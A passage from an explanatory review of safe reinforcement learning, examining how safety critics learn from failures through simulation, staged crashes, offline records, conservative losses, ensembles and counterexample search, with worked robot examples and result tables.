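Some of the unsafe interactions used in training teach the predictor about dangers that the agent would never approach. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) examines which unsafe actions a filter has to recognise to protect one particular controller. The filter replaces the controller's action with the closest action it considers safe, so it has to exclude only the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's choice as the best safe alternative. The paper calls these actions the *critical set* and proves that a filter that allows the best safe alternatives behaves ideally if and only if it excludes this set.

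For example, suppose the controller tells the robot to drift right at 6 centimetres per step, and in this state anything above 4 leads to a fall. The best correction is 4, the closest safe speed. The filter must exclude speeds above 4 and up to 8, because they are no further from 6 than 4 is. If the filter wrongly classifies 15 as safe, it will still never pick 15 over 4, so the robot doesn't need to fall to correct this error.

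This also simplifies exploration. The agent can just follow the filtered controller, which keeps trying actions from the critical set until the filter has excluded them all. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy hovercraft with one state variable and one action variable, starting from a cautious guess. The agent failed four times in 196 samples, with the last failure in the fifteenth of 20 episodes. The final policy differed from the ideal one by 2% of the action range on average, although the learned safe set was 43% smaller than the true one. With a controller that picked actions at random instead, the critical set grew to include every unsafe action available from a recoverable state, and the agent had to learn the whole boundary.

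Only four failures occurred, which is direct evidence that "numerous" doesn't always apply. But the problem had only two dimensions, and the learner was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works well with few data points in low dimensions, rather than a neural network. Its cautious start also supplied prior knowledge of a safe region. The controller was fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy changes throughout training and the critical set changes with it, so an error that is harmless under one policy can cause a fall under a later one. Random exploration adds to the problem by making the agent behave a little like the random controller.

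### From tables to neural networks

The finite-table bounds do not apply to neural safety predictors because they depend on the number of states, and a robot with continuous position and velocity has infinitely many. Dividing the space into cells makes the number finite, but it still grows exponentially with dimension. The division can also make a deterministic system look random, because two states in the same cell may have different futures.

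The proofs also depend on how a table stores estimates. Castellano and colleagues' learner marks unsafe entries permanently, and marking one entry leaves the others unchanged. A network shares its weights across all states, so training on a fall beside the ledge may correctly raise the estimate a metre further along, where the robot has never been. The same update may also wrongly raise the estimate in the middle of the platform, and later training on safe steps may erase what the network learned at the ledge, as happened to Lipton and colleagues' agent on the hill. A network could therefore need far fewer failures than a table, or it could repeat failures that would happen only once with a table. These theorems don't establish which will happen for a given network and task.

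For constrained problems, *sample complexity* usually means the number of steps or episodes an algorithm needs to find a policy that is nearly optimal and satisfies the constraints. It doesn't count failures during training, so a low sample complexity isn't evidence that there were few. An algorithm that needs a million steps might fail three times along the way or 100,000 times. In their study of exploration without a reward, Xiong and colleagues give one formula for the number of episodes until their algorithm can produce a nearly optimal, nearly safe policy, and a separate formula for the constraint violation it accumulates before then.

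## Collecting failures where they do less harm

Designers can often train the predictor on data other than the agent's own steps in the real environment. The argument that some failures are unavoidable assumes that all the data come from those steps. The delivery robot, for example, can repeatedly drive off a simulated platform or practise above a foam mat. Srinivasan and colleagues list several such sources: a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a session with a person present, and records of past incidents such as car accidents. The predictor learns from failures there, and the designers then use it where failures would do more harm. The training failures still happen, so the benefit depends on how much harm they do at the source. It also depends on whether the predictor's estimates are still right in the new setting.

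### Practice first, then the real task

Srinivasan and colleagues train in two phases. During *pretraining*, the agent learns an easier task in an environment where failures are acceptable, and the safety critic learns from those failures. The training algorithm rewards the policy for varying its actions, so that the critic's training data includes many unsafe ones. The designers also choose the risk threshold and the discount factor in this phase, because tuning them on the target task would be unsafe. During *fine-tuning*, the agent starts from the pretrained policy and learns the target task while the critic filters its actions.

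They tested this in three simulated domains. In the first, an agent on a flat surface has to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its movements. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and a longer path goes around the pits. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learns to run without falling, first at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand learns to rotate a cube without dropping it, first by 90 degrees and then by 135. Pretraining took 50,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps respectively.

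During fine-tuning, the agent on the plane fell into the lava about 1% of the time. The quadruped fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an ordinary agent that had pretrained on the same task without a critic. The quadruped also learned faster and more steadily with the critic, because the ordinary agent kept trying unsafe policies that ended its episodes early. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the ordinary agent became better at the task, apparently because the critic was too cautious.

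The risk threshold changed which route the agent on the plane took. At 0.05 it took the long path around the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

All these failure rates cover only fine-tuning. The quadruped was fine-tuned for 500,000 steps, with at most 500 per episode, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. At a 5% failure rate, 1,000 episodes would include 50 falls, compared with about 150 without the critic. Pretraining was just as long and started with an untrained policy. If the robot fell in only 10% of 1,000 pretraining episodes, those 100 falls would equal the number the critic later prevented. Falls don't matter in a simulator, where all of these experiments took place, but pretraining on a real robot could have caused as many falls as the critic prevented.

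Reusing a predictor on several tasks spreads the failures needed to train it across them. If pretraining causes 300 falls and the predictor then prevents 100 falls on each new task, after three tasks it has prevented as many falls as pretraining caused. This holds only if the predictor's estimates stay accurate from one task to the next.

### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions:

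- After pretraining, the critic gives the correct failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, at least one action can lead to another safe state.

They say they make these assumptions for the analysis, not in their experiments. The first excludes the approximation errors that Anderson and colleagues complained about. The fourth excludes the last moment of an unstoppable slide, when every action takes the robot over the edge.

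The second assumption excludes small risks that add up. Suppose the robot stays beside the ledge, and at each step there is a 2% chance that a wheel slips and the robot falls. With the default discount factor of 0.7, the critic's correct estimate $v$ satisfies $v = 0.7 \times (0.02 + 0.98v)$, so $v$ is about 0.045. This is well below the default threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows the robot to continue. But over ten steps, the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

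The third assumption matters most for this remedy, because the target task is different by design. A quadruped running at 0.4 metres per second gets into positions that it rarely reached at 0.3. The critic has to extrapolate there, and the proof doesn't limit its error. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to further work. In their experiments, falls stayed well below those of the ordinary agent, which suggests that a critic can still work after a moderate change of task, but they don't show how large a change would be too much.

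### Crashing on purpose

Before training starts, Thananjeyan and colleagues stage failures and record them as offline data, which they use to pretrain both the safety critic and the recovery policy. In their navigation tasks, a simple program places the agent at random positions and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In the simulated object extraction task, where a gripper must pull out one block without toppling the others, a controller guides the gripper towards the block and adds random noise once it is close, which makes toppling likely.

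This data doesn't have to show the task done well, or done at all. It only has to show different ways to fail. The supplement to their paper gives the size of each dataset and the number of transitions (recorded steps) that contain a violating state:

| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violating state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
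| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Obstacle avoidance on a physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. It had to use only camera images to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The dataset contains up to 649 real collisions, but the researchers decided when and how the arm would hit something, and they could choose obstacles that did little damage.

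On the object extraction task, performance fell sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues left out pretraining on the offline data. It fell much less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. So the two networks learned most of what they needed about toppling blocks from the staged failures.

They measured performance as the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid division by zero. Their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on the physical robot. The simulated results are averages of ten runs, but the physical experiment had only three runs per method.

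The ratio leaves out the staged failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the online violations as curves and give no totals to add to the offline counts, but invented numbers for object extraction show how much the omission could matter. Suppose the recovery method succeeds 400 times with 20 online violations, and a Lagrangian method whose critic is trained on the same offline data succeeds 400 times with 200. The ratios are $401/21 \approx 19$ and $401/201 \approx 2$, so the recovery method's is almost 10 times higher. Adding the 363 offline violations to both gives $401/384 \approx 1.04$ and $401/564 \approx 0.71$, and the recovery method's ratio is then only about 1.5 times higher. An agent that just receives a penalty for each violation needs no offline data. If it also had 400 successes and 200 violations, its ratio would stay at about 2, higher than the recovery method's 1.04.

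A smaller dataset would change this result. On object extraction, the recovery method still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and got much worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, it contained about 18 of them. In the invented example, the recovery method's full ratio would then be $401/39$, or about 10, and it would clearly beat the penalty again. Eighteen staged accidents are worth accepting for a working predictor, and that number is hard to call "numerous". However, the 1,000-transition result comes from a single simulated task in which the critic kept learning online.

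The experiments on the physical robot also show a limit of staged data. Unlike in most of the simulated tasks, none of the violations on the real arm happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had rated the actions that led to them as safe, even though more than a tenth of its offline data showed violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck on the robot.

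### Old records need to include the failures

Staging failures takes time on the robot, so existing records look like an attractive alternative. But many show only successes, because people tend to keep demonstrations that went well. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that training on such records can make an agent less safe.

They built 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. A scripted controller with added noise produced a million steps of offline data, with a label on each step for whether the arm touched the box. The method doesn't train a critic. Instead, a network learns to translate a list of numbers $z$ into a motor command, given the current camera image and a summary $c$ of recent images. Training makes recorded safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely, by increasing

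$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unsafe examples. A further term keeps the summary $c$ from varying too freely. After training, values of $z$ near zero should produce safe commands, and unsafe commands should require values further out. The designers then limit $z$ to a range in which at most 15% of the recorded actions were unsafe. On a new task, the agent learns to choose $z$ within this range, so it has few unsafe actions to choose from.

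Slack and colleagues trained agents for 50,000 steps on each of six tasks. The most useful comparison is with the same kind of model trained only on safe and successful records:

| Task | Violations: safe and unsafe records | Violations: safe records only | Violations: no offline data | Success: safe and unsafe records | Success: safe records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 5,929 | 2,045 | 21.0% | 5.0% |
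| 2 | 51 | 1,576 | 876 | 87.4% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,039 | 1,055 | 89.3% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 455 | 5,056 | 2,736 | 28.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1,707 | 2,796 | 2,188 | 54.4% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 2,085 | 756 | 83.3% | 12.0% |

Across all six tasks, the agents with unsafe examples touched the box 2,840 times, compared with 18,481 times for those with safe examples only. Agents without any offline data had 9,656 violations, about half as many as those with safe examples only. One reason may be that they almost never learned to lift the object, so they probably reached into the box less often. Another explanation, from Slack and colleagues, is that a network that has never seen unsafe actions can mistakenly give them a high likelihood. The results vary widely between runs, especially for the model with safe examples only, but the direction is the same on all six tasks.

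The violations in the million offline steps also count as harm. If the arm touched the box in 1% of those steps, there would be 10,000 violations. Compared with having no offline data, the method avoided 6,816 violations over six tasks, or about 1,136 per task. At that rate, it would take nine similar tasks to prevent more violations than the offline data contained. If the records already exist, using them causes no new harm, so every violation avoided is a net reduction from the first task onward. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that if unsafe records are unavailable and can't be simulated, their method may fail to learn constraints that carry over to new tasks.

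### How much of the cost comes from the network?

A critic trained on the job makes mistakes there that a pretrained critic has already made elsewhere. Ascari and colleagues tested both kinds of critic in a small simulated city. Their agent chooses between *options*, which are fixed sequences of steps such as "drive north to the next intersection". The critic estimates the probability that a whole option is safe, which is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, if an option has three steps that are each safe with probability 0.9, the critic should output $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

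An option's steps don't depend on what the agent chooses afterwards, so old records from any policy can train this critic. That removes one of the main problems with reusing data for an ordinary safety critic. But the estimate doesn't account for what happens after the option ends, so an option that safely reaches an intersection with only dangerous exits would still get a high score.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps, with pedestrians who block the shortest route during school hours. On the smaller map, where the vehicle sometimes repeats its last action by accident, the pretrained critic reduced violations by 99% compared with a Lagrangian method, and a critic that learned during the task reduced them by 80%. On the larger map, there were almost no violations with the pretrained critic, and 83% fewer with the critic that learned during the task than with the Lagrangian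 method.

The difference between the two versions roughly shows how many violations come from training the critic during the task. In the tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian settings led to about 77 violations on the small map and 773 on the large one. Reductions of 80% and 83% would leave about 15 and 130, most of which the pretrained critic avoided. These are estimates from three runs per setting, and they leave out any violations during pretraining. The critic also gets unusually good labels in this task, because hand-written rules and noise-free sensors determine whether each step is safe. A robot with only a fall sensor would probably commit more violations while its critic trained.

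Because the maps are small grids, Ascari and colleagues could also replace the neural critic with a table. It needs one entry for each combination of position, school hours and option, or 4,232 on the small map and 14,792 on the large one. In principle, comparing the two versions could separate failures due to the task from those due to the way a network spreads corrections across states. The researchers plot the violations of both versions but give no totals and don't conclude which needs fewer. In online learning, the network took about 9% more computing time than the table on the large map and 40% more on the small one.

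### Familiar states with different outcomes

A predictor can fail in a new setting even if its data cover every state the agent reaches. Suppose that in simulation the delivery robot slows by 5 centimetres per step, so it needs $15 + 10 + 5 = 30$ centimetres to stop from a speed of 20 centimetres per step. The critic correctly learns that braking 35 centimetres from the ledge is safe. The real robot carries a heavy parcel and slows by only 4 centimetres per step, so it needs $16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 40$ centimetres. It goes over the edge from a state that appeared many times in the critic's data and that the critic always rated as safe.

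If the robot drives faster than in the training data, a program can flag the unfamiliar speed by comparing it with the recorded speeds. The same check would miss the heavy robot, because its position and speed both look normal. To find the error, engineers have to compare outcomes. They could drive the loaded robot along the middle of the platform, brake, and measure how far it slides. A slide of 40 centimetres instead of 30 would reveal the error without a fall. However, engineers would have to suspect the brakes to try this test, and it would miss a patch of oil beside the ledge.

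Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under the quadruped's feet by 25% between pretraining and fine-tuning, and they report that the method still worked. They also trained with random variations in friction and body weight. They ran both tests in simulation and left transfer to a physical robot for future work.

### From the simulator to the machine

Failures do the least harm in simulation, but building an accurate simulator requires some of the knowledge about the robot's dynamics that a neural predictor was supposed to do without. According to *SLAC* (2025), moving a policy directly from simulation to a real robot requires very accurate simulation, which takes time-consuming modelling of objects and repeated measurement of their physical properties. *SLAC* proposes that the robot instead learn a simplified set of actions in a rough simulator, then use those actions to learn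 its tasks in the real world. This reduces the need for accurate simulation, but some of the learning takes place on the real machine again.

Even a good simulator supports only a limited claim about safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, warns that differences in sensor noise, contact physics, motor limits or objects can invalidate a safety claim once the same policy runs on hardware. Success at the task doesn't rule this out. A robot may deliver every parcel in a week of trials and still have the wrong braking distance if it never had to brake near the ledge.

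A common precaution is *domain randomization*, in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights and other properties. *SPiDR* (2025) also raises the safety cost where the versions predict different next states. Even small differences can matter a great deal because they add up along a path. Suppose a robot is moving at 20 centimetres per step, and its speed drops by 6 each step in one version and by 4 in another. The predictions differ by only 2 centimetres after one step, but the total stopping distances are 24 and 40 centimetres. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid places where its safety depends on which version is right. It doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to vary, because all the versions will then make the same wrong prediction.

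Another approach is to let the robot continue learning after the transfer from simulation. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) observes that most transfer methods don't consider safety directly and adapt the policy only during the initial training. It describes a method that learns safe behaviour in a randomized simulation and then keeps adapting on the real system. Until the robot's estimates fit the new conditions, any step it takes there is potentially unsafe, although a robot with a roughly correct predictor should need fewer such steps than one that starts untrained.

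The most recent hardware results suggest that some parts of a safety system transfer from simulation more easily than others. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system for robot arms that follow instructions using camera images. A risk predictor reduces the images to four kinds of risk information, and a separate decision module uses these to intervene, for example by moving the arm back to an earlier safe position. The decision module was transferred from simulation to the real arms unchanged, but the risk predictor had to be fine-tuned on labelled real images because they differ from simulated ones.

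On three physical tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), the system reduced hazards by about 78% on average without lowering the success rate. Each task had only 25 runs, so a few more hazards would change the figure noticeably. The 78% compares the real arms with and without the system, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the risk predictor lost between simulation and hardware, or how many hazards it would have missed without the newly labelled images.

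## Making each failure teach more

A predictor trained in a simulator still makes mistakes on the real robot, and correcting some of them requires a fall. Each fall provides a label for one action in one state. The training method determines how much that label changes the network's predictions for other states, and what the network outputs where it has no labels at all.

### A loss that pushes risk upwards

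The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, a design that Anderson and colleagues later adapted as a baseline, deliberately overestimates risk. Training minimises this loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\ a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual target for a safety critic. The squared error fits the critic to the recorded outcomes. The term weighted by $\alpha$ lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for the actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. It reverses the sign of a term in conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that lowers estimates of reward when learning from offline data.

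The effect is easiest to see in a table with a separate entry for every action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$. Suppose that bursts to the right make up 10% of the records beside the ledge, and the policy now chooses them 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the paper's tests, their estimated risk rises by 0.5. If the records contain no bursts to the right at all, nothing holds the estimate down, and it rises to the critic's cap of 1.

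The same formula can lower an estimate. If an action makes up 40% of the records but only 20% of the policy's choices, its estimated risk falls by 0.25, so an action with a true risk of 0.2 would look completely safe. Although the critic is conservative on average over the policy's choices, it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

### The threshold and the limit on policy change

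The risk threshold changes after every batch of episodes:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat{V}\right)$$

$\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure per episode, and $\hat{V}$ is the share of episodes that failed in the previous batch. With $\chi = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.0005 after a batch without failures and 0.0002 after one with 3% failures. After a batch with 6% failures, the threshold is negative, so no probability can be below it.

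The proof depends on this threshold, but the threshold makes little difference in the program as the researchers describe it. With a full set of 100 draws, the program takes the action with the lowest estimate, whether or not any draw meets the threshold. The allowed rate $\chi$ still affects behaviour through a Lagrange multiplier.

The method also limits how much each update can change the policy. The failure rate is measured under the old policy, so it is a good estimate for the new one only if the two behave similarly. The researchers measure the difference with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They limit its average over the visited states to $\delta = 0.01$. Suppose the policy chooses between a burst to the right and one alternative. If the divergence is the same in every state, a single update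 can raise the probability of the burst from 10% to just under 15%.

These parts together give a bound on the new policy's probability of failure, which holds with high probability:

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\zeta$ is the sampling error from estimating the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the constraint advantage. The last term accounts for the change of policy, and $m$ is the new policy's largest average constraint advantage, positive or negative, in any state. If $\Delta$ is large enough, it cancels the error terms and the failure probability stays below $\chi$.

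This condition is hard to meet with the settings from the tests. The last term is about $1{,}400\,m$ and the overestimation term is $100\,\Delta$, so $\Delta$ has to exceed $14\,m$ even without sampling error. The researchers can guarantee only that $m$ is at most 2. At that value, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, but it cannot be more than 2 because the critic's output is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The bound can therefore keep failures below $\chi$ only if $m$ happens to be less than about 0.14.

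Small policy steps help by shrinking the last term, but they also weaken the overestimation. When the policy barely changes, its actions match those in the recent records, and the part of the loss weighted by $\alpha$ almost cancels. For the same reason, the minimum $\alpha$ in the paper's condition grows without limit as successive policies become identical.

### How fast the total number of failures can grow

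A fixed allowed rate permits a steady stream of failures. For the total to grow more slowly, the designers have to lower the allowed rate over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ in episode $t$. The researchers then prove that the total number of failures after $T$ steps is of order

$$\sqrt{|S||A|T}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

The proof adds up the allowed failure rate and the sampling error. If the allowed rate is $1/\sqrt{t}$, it falls to 10% at episode 100 and 1% at episode 10,000, and the allowed failures over those 10,000 episodes total about 200. Four times as many episodes would double that total. The sampling error for each pair of state and action is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, and adding it up over all visits and pairs gives the formula above. For the robot on a platform of 36 squares with four actions,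 10,000 episodes of 20 steps give $\sqrt{144 \times 200{,}000}$, or about 5,400, before unknown constants. That is more than half of all the episodes, so the bound is not very informative for a run of this length.

The result requires that the allowed rate shrink as described, that the agent be able to count its visits to each state and action, and that the overestimation in every round be large enough to cancel the effect of the policy change. Counting visits is impossible if position and velocity are continuous. Xiong and colleagues' bound for noisy, graded costs also grows with the square root of $T$.

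### What happened in the tests

The researchers tested the method in five simulated domains with continuous states. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In one task a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, and in another it had to keep the block inside a boundary. A quadruped had to walk without falling. The only safety information was a 0-or-1 failure signal. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each result is an average over four random seeds.

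The baselines were an ordinary agent, the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization, and a safety critic made of 20 networks. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures per episode, but later in training.

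"Up to 50%" describes the best case, and the paper plots average and cumulative failures as curves without giving exact figures in a table. It gives the allowed rate for the comparison as 0.03 in one place and 0.05 in another. The quadruped began with a controller that could already stand, so its failure count leaves out the falls an untrained robot would have while learning to stand. The tests don't check the square-root bound, since they used fixed allowed rates in continuous domains.

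Failures still occurred with an allowed rate of zero. Across the settings, the average number of failures per episode fell below the allowed rate after about 500 episodes. At 500 steps each, that is up to 250,000 potentially unsafe interactions.

The researchers blame these failures mainly on the critic's approximation error early in training. The theorem has no term for that error; it accounts for sampling error in the measured failure rate and otherwise assumes that the critic overestimates the danger by enough on average. A new network might overestimate the danger in the middle of the platform and underestimate it at the ledge. The robot could then go over the ledge even though the average is still an overestimate. The proof also requires every executed action to pass the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that their limit of 100 draws violates this early in training. Finally,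 a limit on the probability of failure allows some failures even when it holds.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the overestimation. The researchers tried $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and performance was nearly the same. If overestimation had been the main cause, a hundredfold change in its weight would probably have changed the results. Choosing the least risky of 100 draws may have caused much of the improvement. Comparing these runs with runs at $\alpha = 0$ would separate the two effects.

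Adding 1,000 labelled steps to the replay buffer before training also reduced failures for every method in the car task, most clearly for the conservative critic.

### Disagreement among several networks

Several networks trained on the same records can also show where data are thin. They start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree where the records determine the answer and to differ where the networks must extrapolate. If five networks predict risks of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for a burst to the right, the robot probably has little experience of that burst. It probably has more if all five predict 0.05.

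Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share their data and usually their design. The two platforms look identical to the robot's sensors, so all five networks, trained on the same safe records, could learn that the edge is harmless.

Ju and colleagues use five networks for their simulated quadruped and combine their predictions with *conditional value at risk*, which averages only the worst outcomes. They set it to 0.4, so it averages the worst 40%, or the two highest of the five predicted risks. In the example above, the ordinary average of the risks is 0.31, while the average of the two highest is 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the action only if it used conditional value at risk.

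They also use the disagreement in the opposite direction. Their filter moves a proposed action just far enough to satisfy a safety condition, but it accepts a smaller correction where the networks disagree. The correction is

$$u^* - u^0 = \frac{\text{shortfall}}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\, g$$

where $u^0$ is the proposed action, $g$ is the slope of the safety estimate with respect to the action, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and $\lambda_s$ is 1,000. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the extra term in the denominator is 0.00009. If the slope has a length of 1, the correction hardly changes. If it has a length of 0.01, the correction shrinks by almost half. Disagreement therefore weakens the filter mainly where the critic can barely distinguish one action from another. Without this term, a tiny slope would produce an enormous correction.

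They also draw 80% of their training samples from the buffer of unsafe steps, so each of the rare falls has more influence on training. But this oversampling inflates the risk estimates, as it did for Lipton and colleagues' fear model.

In tests with unexpected pushes, the quadruped with this predictor fell less often than one without a safety method or one with a filter that looks only one step ahead. Those tests measured the finished system, so they don't show whether the ensemble reduced falls during training.

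### Learning how far away danger is

A predictor can learn more from a failure if every step before it gets a graded label. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a "steps-to-cost" network that predicts from a state how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe one. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps that were left. If the agent never reached an unsafe state, the label is the largest number the network can predict, 40 or 80 depending on the task.

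A single fall after 30 steps therefore produces 30 different labels. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances. This lets it tell apart a place that is always ten steps from danger and one where the agent either fails immediately or not at all, even though a single risk figure could be the same for both.

The system gives the policy the predicted distance to failure along with information about its current state, rather than using the prediction to block actions. The policy can then apply what it learns in one dangerous place to another that looks different but is equally close to failure. The training records come from recent policies as well as the current one, so they cover more states, but the predicted distance then depends partly on older behaviour.

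Mani and colleagues added the network to six existing algorithms. In one task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to turn a pen without dropping it. For four of the algorithms, the averages over five runs were:

| Algorithm | Drops without the network | Drops with it | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
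| Lagrangian method with a feedback controller | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| Remaining cost budget added to the state | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| Alternating between reward and constraint | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

On the hand task, drops fell by 20% to 31%, although the results varied considerably between runs. In a driving simulator, total cost fell by 3% to 26%. The improvement was smaller on two navigation tasks, where the cost per step fell by about 7% for constrained policy optimization. The network makes better use of failures, but even the best result on the hand task included more than 4,600 drops, which is still a lot for training a physical hand.

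When Mani and colleagues gave the policy an ordinary estimate of the probability of failure as the feature instead, performance did not improve. They think this is because the algorithm's own cost estimate already contained that information. A distance estimate trained only on the current policy's steps helped, but less than one trained on a wider range of experience.

The distance estimate also transferred between tasks. After training on a navigation task with buttons to press, it helped an agent learn a different navigation task faster, even when the estimate was not trained further. A network trained from scratch on the new task eventually did better, because the hazards there were distributed differently. Training the transferred network further closed that gap, and the agent met its cost limit sooner. The method works poorly when danger is certain but distant. On a long single-track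 road that ends at a cliff, the first states look safe because the cliff is many steps away.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

The designers can also search for errors instead of waiting for the robot to run into them. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) proposed this for an agent already known to be unsafe. A *counterexample* is a starting state from which the policy eventually reaches a failure.

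Suppose a search program finds that the robot falls whenever it starts 30 centimetres from the ledge at full speed. If the critic rates that start as safe, the critic can't help improve the policy there. The procedure retrains the critic until it rates every known counterexample as unsafe, then changes the policy until the critic rates those starts as safe. The new policy may have new faults, or the critic may be wrong about it, so the procedure repeats the search and both steps. If the search method is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, and the procedure stops, the final policy is safe from every starting state.

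However, the procedure may never stop, because training on the changed policy may erase what the critic learned about the original policy's unsafe behavior, and the next update can then bring that policy back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe episodes in the critic's training data, which is also how Ju and colleagues protect their predictor from forgetting.

The guarantee applies only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it doesn't cover a wheel that slips at random. The procedure also assumes a simulator where failures do no harm. Boetius and Leue left experiments to later work, so the paper doesn't show how many failures the search would avoid.

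### When caution prevents its own correction

Deliberately overestimating risk can prevent early failures, but it also makes a filter block more actions that are safe, and blocked actions never produce the labels that would correct the estimates.

The fallback in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* partly avoids this trap. The researchers point out that if the critic overestimates risk too much, a filter that kept drawing actions until one passed would stop the agent completely. Taking the least risky draw instead breaks the safety guarantee, but the agent keeps moving and collecting labels. The fallback helps less with an action that always looks slightly riskier than its alternatives, because the agent will keep choosing those.

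A builder can notice the problem by comparing the predicted risk with the outcomes of the actions the robot did take. A conservative critic should predict more failures than occur, but the excess should shrink as records accumulate. If it still predicts 20 falls per 100 crossings after 1,000 safe crossings of the same stretch, it is not learning from them. Another sign is a risk estimate that is equally high beside the ledge and in the middle of the platform. The builder can also count the different places the robot visits per episode. If that number falls while the return stays low, the robot may be avoiding the task to stay safe. These checks can't show whether the blocked actions were safe, so the builder would have to try a sample of them in a simulator or above a foam mat.

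Mani and colleagues saw two of these signs in a grid world where an agent had to cross an island without entering the water and received a penalty for each failure. After early failures, the agent rated actions poorly everywhere and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

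The simulated hand behaved similarly under constrained policy optimization. As the researchers lowered the cost limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less, and at 0.01 it stopped moving. They therefore used 0.1 for the results in the table above.

Neither agent had a critic designed to overestimate, so these cases are only indirect evidence about such critics. More direct evidence comes from Mani and colleagues, who ran the conservative critic on two navigation tasks and found that it kept costs low but performed poorly at the tasks. In its original tests, it had earned at least as much reward as the other methods. Over-caution therefore seems to depend on the task and settings. These results show that over-caution happens, but they are too few and too selective to show how often.

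Restarting the learner is a known remedy for an agent that has learned too much from its first experiences. Mani and colleagues tried it on the island, where it caused significantly more failures and did not significantly improve performance.

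## Computing failures from a learned model instead of suffering them

A robot can learn how far it slides by braking in the middle of the platform, where a long slide does no harm. Even a safe step gives it a new position and speed, which carry much more information than a fall sensor's reading of 0. With these measurements and the location of the platform's edge, a program can calculate which actions would take the robot over the edge, without the robot having to fall first.

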